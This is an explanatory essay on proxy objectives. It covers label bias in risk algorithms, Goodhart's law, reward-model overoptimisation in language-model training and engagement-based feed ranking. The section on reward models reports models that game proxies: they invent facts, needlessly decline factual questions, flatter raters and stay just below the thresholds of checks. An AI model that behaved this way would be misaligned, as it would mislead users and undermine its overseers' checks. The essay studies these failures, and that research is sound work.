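Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and here we calculate it among people who share the other inputs. Because the squared adjustment can't be negative, any adjustment increases the error when the covariance is zero or negative. An input can also increase the error when its covariance is positive but too small to outweigh the squared adjustment.

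If the proxy differs from the truth only by random, independent noise, the usual advice that more information helps is generally right. The danger comes from errors that follow a pattern, such as those in arrest records when police concentrate on certain areas.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They used real rearrest data but had to simulate offending, because nobody records it. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and hurt when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They could not tell from the data which assumption was true.

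Health records allowed a firmer test, because they include a measure of need. Obermeyer's team had released an artificial dataset that imitates the hospital's records, and the researchers used it to train two models to predict costs. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had only the 128 that described current health, without past spending or demographic details. The model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients.

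*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) supports part of this. In its experiments, faulty labels harmed fairness more when other inputs strongly indicated a person's group, and removing those inputs could reduce the harm. But the hospital's original algorithm excluded race and was still biased, so dropping inputs is a poor substitute for a better label when one is available.

### What an auditor can check

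The auditor should first ask which recorded variable the system predicts. In one example from the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, the staff say only that their algorithm predicts "risk", but the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts costs. The auditor then writes down what an ideal system would predict for the decision being made, a step that software cannot do. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal a bad target, because the test data usually contain the same faulty label as the training data.

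Once both targets are written down, the auditor can sort people into bands by score and, within each band, compare groups on the best available measure of the ideal target. If people with equal scores have unequal needs, the label is probably the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions this way.

The most useful next step is to train the same model on several candidate labels, as in the table above, and see which patients gain or lose a place. Doctors could then read the records of patients who get a place under one label but not another.

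*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers a quicker way to compare labels. Its measure estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. With 1,024 patients from the care-management data, the measure differed clearly between high-risk Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but the study detected no difference when the label was chronic conditions, which agrees with the earlier findings. A label could still be wrong for both groups even when the measure shows no difference between them.

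Paying experts to establish the truth for a small sample is often worthwhile, even if the sample is too small for training. The sample must include cases the label marks as negative. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined a language model's labels for whether job advertisements offered remote work. About 95% of the jobs the model marked as remote really were, yet using its labels made the estimated link between remote work and pay nearly 40% too low, mostly because the model had missed some remote jobs. The people checking the advertisements should also not see the pay, in case a high salary makes them more inclined to call a job remote.

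When nobody can observe the true outcome, an auditor can still compare several imperfect measures of it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds to the comparison an outcome that the system should not predict, such as a sensitive attribute. A hiring score has a serious problem if it tracks applicants' gender more closely than it tracks any reasonable measure of their work. A score that passes this test may still have the wrong target.

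Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. The 2021 playbook suggests estimating race from surnames and addresses if an organisation has no records of it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that such estimates can hide real disparities or create false ones, so auditors should treat the results as a reason to investigate further.

Comparing labels also helps less if they all share a flaw. Patients have to see a doctor to get a chronic condition diagnosed or a blood test done, so people who struggle to get care may look healthier than they are on both measures. Adding measures from the same hospital's records will not reveal the needs of people who never came in.

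The programme was meant to find the patients who would benefit most, and need is itself a proxy for that. An extra nurse may do little for a patient with eight chronic conditions but keep one with three out of hospital. No record shows how the same patient would have fared both with the programme and without it, so the training data can't include each patient's benefit. A health system could estimate the benefit for groups of patients by allocating some places by lottery and comparing patients who got a place with those who didn't.

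## Estimating how far stronger optimisation widens the gap

A better label narrows the gap between an objective and its purpose, but the gap can widen again when a system searches hard for high scores. People usually check a proxy on ordinary cases, such as last year's patients or the answers a model already gives. Optimisation picks out the highest-scoring cases, which are seldom ordinary, and the proxy may not track the purpose in those cases. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. It is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

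### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates them with height and skill at basketball:

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. A random seven-foot man is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6′3″.
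- **Extremal.** Very high scores come from unusual conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal.** Somebody raises the score by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- **Adversarial.** People who know the measure manipulate it for their own ends. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

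The mechanisms often occur together, as they may when a chatbot flatters its raters or a coding agent games its tests, but they need different remedies. Regressional error is unavoidable but mild, and the highest-scoring option is still the best bet. Against extremal failure, the post recommends choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it leads to unfamiliar conditions. Keeping the measure secret can help against human adversaries, though Garrabrant doubts it would work against a superintelligent one.

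### The simplest case

Suppose the score U is the true value V plus an independent error X, where V and X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If an option scores 3, the expected values of V and X are each 1.5, because V and X have the same distribution and add up to 3.

The longer derivation shows where the rest of the uncertainty lies. A true value of *v* requires an error of 3 − *v*, so its probability is proportional to:

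*exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(3 − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − 1.5)² − 2.25)*

This is a bell curve centred on 1.5 with a variance of one half. For other variances, the expected true value is:

*score × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X))*

An option scoring 3 has an expected value of 2.4 if the error variance is 0.25, 0.6 if it is 4, and 0.3 if it is 9. The score overstates the value more as the error variance grows, but a higher score always means a higher expected value, so harder optimisation still selects better options on average. A developer who wants to know how good the winner is can score it again with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's.

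In practice, errors are rarely independent of true value. A grader may overrate an answer because it leaves out necessary doubts. If the true value V and the error X are jointly normal with covariance *c*, the fraction becomes (Var(V) + *c*) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2*c*). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that expected true value still rises with the score if true value varies more than the error. Otherwise it can fall. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so a score of 3 implies an expected true value of −0.75.

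### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score also needs a high true value. This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

Take an error with the density 2 ÷ (π(1 + *x*²)²). Its variance is 1, the same as before. Keeping V normal gives these expected true values:

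| Score | With normal error | With heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

A developer who checked only options scoring 3 would see no difference. A score of 20 is far more likely to come from a single rare, large error than from an exceptionally good option, so the developer could infer almost nothing from it about the option's true value.

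Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version under four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stricter property than being heavy-tailed. At high thresholds, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely as one error to exceed the threshold.
- V has a sufficiently thinner tail. For some power *p* above 1, *tᵖ* × P(V > *t*) becomes negligible compared with P(X > *t*) as *t* grows.

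In that case, as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the options above it returns to the average for all options, so selection eventually does no better or worse on average than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls over-optimisation "weak" Goodhart when it is useless and "strong" Goodhart when it is harmful.

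Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. Expected true value rises without limit as optimisation strengthens if the error X is independent of true value, P(X > *t* + 1) ÷ P(X > *t*) tends to zero as *t* grows, and true value has a finite mean but no upper limit. This result also depends on independence. Suppose the score is exact except for options with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. That error has a thin tail and averages zero, yet the top scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors.

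### What a penalty for straying can do

Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*KL = sum over all answers of P × log(P/Q)*

Q is the starting model's probability of giving an answer and P is the trained model's. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model would rarely give.

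If scores have thin tails, limiting the divergence also limits how far the average score can move. For normal scores with variance 1, a divergence of K can raise the average by at most √(2K). Heavy tails remove this limit. Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above a large number *x* is 1/*x*³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A trained model that does so once in a hundred answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10. Its divergence is only about 0.15, which with normal scores could raise the average by at most 0.55. Aiming for rarer and higher scores would produce the same gain with even less divergence.

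If those scores are pure error, users gain nothing. The penalty therefore cannot rule out a model that stays close to the starting point and earns an enormous reward but is no more useful. If true value has thin tails and the divergence is small, the penalty does keep average true value near its starting level, but this limits the possible benefit as well as the damage. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but a share-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

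None of this proves that training will find such a model. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly thin-tailed. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. They did not search every possible text, and both models are now old.

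### Measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true scores. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. They then optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies using either best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

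The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold curves fitted these formulas:

*best-of-n: d(α − βd)*

*reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)*

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy fails. The best-of-*n* formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose it from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

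Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. Normally distributed error that was independent of the true value could not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. Kwa and colleagues, whose own tests suggested thin tails, think the most likely explanation is error that depends on the true value.

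Newer measurements show that a fall is only one possible outcome. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with a standard KL penalty. They calculated the share of the proxy's gain that true reward did not match:

*1 − (gain in true reward ÷ gain in proxy reward)*

The share was between 41% and 66% at the end of training, depending on the pairing of model and proxy. True reward levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute this to the penalty.

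The average stayed flat, but behaviour changed greatly. One proxy rewarded confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, towns and novels in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other proxy rewarded looking diligent, and models trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

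Optimising a proxy sometimes fails to improve the true reward even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but returns diminish quickly under either fit. Their theory suggests letting the divergence grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so doubling the permitted divergence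 requires squaring the amount of relevant data. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a model against the proxies.

Larger models do not remove the problem either. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scale and a better reward both reduced reward hacking, but the best combination, at 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. Updating the proxy during training can also fail to solve it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only numerical scores from an expert model failed within 200 training steps of every update.

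### Does optimisation need a limit?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimisation, because continuing without one is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. Their argument begins with a standard decomposition. A trained model's shortfall from the ideal is the sum of three errors, none of which can be negative:

- **Approximation error**, because the model cannot represent every function.
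- **Estimation error**, because its training data are finite.
- **Optimisation error**, because training stops before finding the best settings.

A trained model almost never satisfies its objective perfectly, but the shortfall isn't necessarily large or harmful.

To argue that stronger optimisation does harm, they rely on the two papers by El-Mhamdi and colleagues. They reason that human preferences are complex, so the discrepancy between proxy and goal can grow in many directions and is unlikely to have the thin tail that safety requires. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default", but the theorems do not establish this judgement about real systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case is a single example, constructed so that large errors accompany low true values. In that example, a *thinner* tail makes true value fall faster, so tail thickness alone does not determine whether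 optimisation does harm. Under Kwa and colleagues' conditions, heavy-tailed error makes selection useless but not harmful.

The 2026 plateaus are also evidence against assuming collapse by default, although they come from small models under a penalty. But Gao and colleagues measured declines even with thin-looking tails, which therefore don't guarantee safety. They also warn that their curves may no longer hold if models become able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

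Maier and colleagues next claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. But people can rate samples of a system's output without such a formula, and Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores well beyond the range they had fitted. The claim is stronger when raters can't recognise a bad result, or recognise it only after the damage is irreversible. Wiener worried about these conditions in 1960, and a developer who faces them cannot safely wait to measure a decline before acting.

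The argument therefore supports limiting how hard developers optimise any *given* proxy, with a wider margin where errors are irreversible. It doesn't establish a general limit on AI training, since a better proxy moves the breaking point. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early or restricting a model's capacity. But if the breaking point is unknowable, developers can't know how early to stop. These measurements also give little support for restricting capacity, because Gao and colleagues found that a larger model over-optimised no more than a smaller one.

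### Deciding when to stop

A proxy is safe to optimise as long as the outputs that further optimisation makes more likely are also better for the purpose, including on any serious harm that an average would hide. Independent, thin-tailed error in the proxy would guarantee that average value rises, but developers can't assume that a learned reward model has this kind of error, so they have to measure whether the outputs are getting better.

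The developer can do some of this estimation before training by drawing 1,000 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, letting the proxy choose the best of 10, 100 and 1,000, and asking people to rate the chosen answers without seeing the proxy's scores. If the ratings stop improving after 100, the proxy is already close to its limit. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges much further from the starting model than best-of-*n* does for a similar effect, so the developer should carry over to training the proxy score at which ratings flattened, not the divergence. This test may still be too optimistic. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning taught one model to exploit its proxy's bias towards formatting, which best-of-*n* had not revealed.

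The raters should concentrate on the best-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that a proxy that ranks the best answers wrongly can look acceptable after light optimisation and then fail badly under stronger optimisation. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy on the best answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers optimise against them.

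During training, the most useful number is the true gain since the last checkpoint. Suppose the proxy has risen by 0.5 standard deviations since then and human ratings by 0.05. By Wang and colleagues' formula, 90% of the latest proxy gain is empty, meaning that true gain doesn't match it, even if the share for the whole run is much lower. In one of their runs, true reward peaked at step 370 of 600, yet the empty share for the whole run was only 39% at the end. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing a gain as small as 0.1 from chance takes about 800 independent answers per checkpoint, though rating the same prompts each time can reduce this.

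*Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over recent outputs. A correlation near zero is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that optimisation has stopped helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the correlation among top scorers tends to zero even in the normal case where true value keeps rising.

Developers can also build some of these checks into the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score on random answers and added a penalty for the amount by which the proxy's score was too high. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Random checks worked as well per check as checks aimed at suspicious answers, and there was an early sign that models learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered the targeted checks. Any ratings used for training become part of the objective, so developers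 need a separate set to decide when to stop training.

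## Using clicks and viewing time as a measure of what users want

A developer can pay people to rate a few thousand chatbot answers, but a social media service picks from thousands of posts every time somebody opens it, which is far too often to ask for ratings. Most services therefore use engagement, meaning behaviour they already record, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. If viewers want videos they will be glad to have watched, engagement is an imperfect proxy for that, because people do not always do what they want to do.

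### How a feed ranks posts

A ranking system predicts what a person will do with each post and adds up the predictions. X, formerly Twitter, has published unusually full details of how it does this. It added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") (Antipov, 2026).

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of that code, traces a single request for the "For You" feed. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows. For each post, a model estimates about sixty quantities, most of them probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The system multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the post's score. It keeps the 50 highest-scoring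 posts and shows 35 of them.

Here is how four of the August weights would score two invented posts, leaving out the other predictions:

| Predicted action | Weight | Holiday photo | Provocative opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| **Score** | | **0.097** | **0.193** |

The opinion scores twice as high, although this person is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it.

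X applies the weights to predictions about what one viewer will do, not to counts of what other people did, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports have a huge weight partly because they are so rare that a smaller weight would make no difference. X then adjusts the total score. For example, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%.

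Platforms choose these weights and change them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out after an earlier release in 2023. At that time a predicted reply counted for 54 times as much as a predicted like, going by the figures in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 the ratio was 10. It is unlikely that people's wish to reply had fallen that much.

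In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a commentary on the early December 2026 release, Mick reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to these posts do not count towards their rank, though Mick could not confirm that the last setting needed to exclude them is switched on. The label defends against the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since people who post have a reason to provoke replies if they know that replies raise a post's rank.

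### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A feed like this treats users' behaviour as evidence of what they want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The two often agree. Someone who watches every new cello video to the end probably likes the cello.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives an example of how behaviour may not reflect what a person wants. A party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

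Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Three properties of the content determine what happens:

- **Value (*v*)** is what an item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested. The user could spend the same time on something else worth *W*.
- **Span (*q*)** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
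- **Moreishness (*p*)** is the probability that an item pulls the impulsive self straight on to the next one, before the reflective self can decide to leave.

A session then has two phases. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it would like to stop, but the impulsive self carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

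*average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

Take two services on which an item is worth 4 and the user's time is worth 1:

| | Valued service | Regretted service |
|---|---|---|
| Span *q* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness *p* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items the user wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Items the user did not want | 1 | 4 |
| Session length | 6 | 6 |
| Net benefit | 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = **14** | 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = **2** |

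Recording more sessions would not tell the two services apart. A session's length is the sum of two random waiting times, one governed by *q* and the other by *p*, so swapping *q* and *p* leaves the probability of every length unchanged. On both services, for instance, one session in ten ends after a single item. Real services also record likes and comments, but these help only if someone already knows which of them come from the reflective self.

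Suppose the regretted service runs a series of tests and keeps every change that lengthens sessions. If the changes work by raising moreishness from 0.8 to about 0.857, the average session grows from six items to eight and the user's benefit falls from 2 to nothing. After one more such change, the user can see that visits are no longer worthwhile and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

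Engagement can also be a misleading measure when people aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than a short video that answers their question, but each minute is worth less to them. Maximising engagement does come close to maximising benefit if nothing on the service strongly tempts people to keep watching and everything on it has about the same value. That temptation is not always bad, because the most gripping items may also be the ones people enjoy most.

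The model's weakest point is its assumption that the reflective self's wishes are the user's real ones. A person who plans to watch lectures and ends up enjoying football clips has not necessarily made a mistake. The model is more convincing about the cause of the problem. Courts have begun to consider whether companies are liable for designs that hold people's attention, as in the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube, but Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only to benefit its users. Even that platform goes wrong, because it can observe only what users do.

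### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in practice by surveying 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered the same questions about every tweet, in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

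The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers about the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
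| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. Because platforms test their algorithms for whether people come back, the researchers had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more of the other three emotions in the survey, which were anger, sadness and anxiety.

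The comparison held constant whom each person followed, so users' choice of accounts can't explain the extra anger, but the engagement weights may not explain all of it. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, re-analysed the data by account, using 376 participants balanced between left and right. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of them and the ranked feeds of 179. Accounts gained visibility if they posted agitating material, which fits the original finding, but also if Musk replied to or retweeted them. These are correlations, and the audit compared whole feeds, so it can't separate the effect of engagement from the effect of anything else Twitter was promoting.

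The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and X has since replaced the algorithm. But a later study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found a similar mismatch. It scored 715 X users on 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their "For You" feeds with the posts from accounts they followed. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in the feed than posts in line with them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the ranking algorithm treats those replies as a sign of interest.

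### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed for each user from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets they had collected for that person. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's.

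Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and the feed became less partisan mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. People who are asked what they want to see may well choose to hear more from those who agree with them. Stanford HAI raises the same worry about a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values.

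Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers reduced the problem by breaking those ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. The feed became much less hostile without showing more of the reader's own side. Favouring those tweets is a choice about what is good for the public, and asking users about their own preferences would not have produced it.

The new feed was only simulated, so nobody used it, and half of its candidates were tweets that the engagement ranking had already picked. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to see.

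### The platforms' case for engagement

Companies have good reasons to prefer behavioural data to surveys. Every user produces it in every session without extra effort, and it reflects users' current interests. Surveys produce far less data, by orders of magnitude according to Kleinberg and colleagues. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, lists the quantity and quality of data among the main barriers to using other signals. It also suggests that those signals could improve results for both platforms and society.

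A service already records how long its users watch, but it has to ask them whether they regret it. Detecting a small change in regret takes many answers. Suppose the service wants to know whether a new ranking has raised the share of viewers who regret their last session from 20% to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 6,500 answers from people with the new ranking and another 6,500 from people with the old one. If one person in fifty answers, it has to ask about 650,000 people.

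Surveys can also be wrong. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, and most of us would rather tell a researcher that we like documentaries than that we like celebrity gossip. A question about a single post doesn't measure the effect of seeing forty similar ones in a row. People also don't always reflect before giving a quick rating to a video or a chatbot's answer.

The platforms' best argument is based on retention, which is whether people keep using the service over weeks and months. Someone can get stuck in one long session, but returning the next day requires a new decision. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self makes that decision, so regular visits are much better evidence of benefit than long ones.

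Their model also requires users to predict correctly how a visit will turn out. Real people return out of habit, or follow a friend's link without having decided to visit. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users design themselves, cites research suggesting that around one person in four shows signs of problematic or addictive social media use, and studies in which people reported better wellbeing after leaving social media. If some people keep returning to a service but feel better after leaving it, high retention does not show that the service is good for them.

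### Experiments on live feeds

Only changing real feeds and following people over time can show what another objective would do. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest independent test of this kind. They persuaded 9,386 Americans to install a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The rest received one of five alternatives:

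- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third swapped political posts for ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth swapped them for posts that a language model expected both parties to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources.

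| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankings |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 SD |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Wellbeing | No effect found |

The fall in hostility narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. Since the researchers tested ten main outcomes, one result that only just passes the 5% threshold would be weak evidence by itself. But Piccardi and colleagues found a fall of 2.1 points in 2025, after ten days of moving hostile posts down on X, and the two results make each other more credible.

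The extra time people spent on X is the most useful finding for a platform. If X's ranking had already held attention as well as possible, any change should have reduced use. Outsiders changed it for a social purpose and use went up slightly, so a company may be able to improve its feed without people using it less. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

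Participants' experience got slightly worse, mainly among those shown added news or stereotype-breaking posts. Those rankings also added posts from accounts the participants did not follow, which may have displaced posts they cared about. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without detectably worsening participants' experience.

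A feed's objective may still affect wellbeing, despite the wellbeing result in these experiments. None of the five rankings aimed to give people what they said they wanted, and none changed anything else on their phones. The experiments did not test whether ranking a feed by stated preferences would make its users happier.

Switching the ranking off altogether is not clearly an improvement. Gauthier and colleagues moved X users between the ranked and chronological feeds in a study published in 2026. Stray and colleagues report that the effects on engagement and political opinions were mixed, and that hostility between parties did not change.

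Very small changes to recommendations can alter how much people watch. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a campaign on a video platform that affected at most one recommendation in 400. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. A company that counted only hours would record this as a success, but it could not determine from its viewing data whether people who watched at night had enjoyed it or just lost sleep.

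### Combining behaviour, surveys and later outcomes

A service can keep behaviour as its main source of data and use surveys to interpret it. It asks a random sample of users about posts they have just seen, then trains a model to predict their answers from the post and the behaviour predictions that the ranking already uses. The predicted answer becomes another term in the ranking score and is available for every post, even though few people fill in surveys. Milli and colleagues describe similar earlier work, in which passive behaviour such as lingering counts only as far as it agrees with stated preferences and helps to predict them.

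The service should check those predictions separately for different kinds of content. In the Twitter audit, users' average preference for the ranked tweets was +0.06 standard deviations overall but −0.18 for the political ones.

Researchers can also ask users about whole sessions, and Kleinberg and colleagues show how to compare users' satisfaction with session length. According to their formulas, users gain from four-item sessions on both services above, by about 8 on the valued service and 4 on the regretted one. From 20-item sessions, they gain about 53 on the valued service but lose about 9 on the regretted one. The survey therefore has to include enough people who have just finished a long session, even though they may be the least inclined to answer.

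Another simple test is to show a prompt suggesting a break, which gives the reflective self a chance to leave. A prompt before a randomly chosen item would end the session about 17% of the time on the valued service, where one item in six is unwanted, and about 67% of the time on the regretted service. Real users would ignore some prompts, but a large difference between, for example, gossip and science videos would suggest which are more moreish. Some people may prefer to control the ranking directly. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see how it works and change it.

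Later outcomes are a check on all of these. Suppose the user's time becomes worth 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the weather has improved. The benefit of a visit falls from 14 to 8 on the valued service, and from 2 to −4 on the regretted one, whose user stops visiting. The remaining sessions are as long as before, so measuring only their length would not reveal that this user left. The service should therefore count everyone who had the new ranking, including those who left, and compare them with a random group that kept the old one. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a two-week test is too short.

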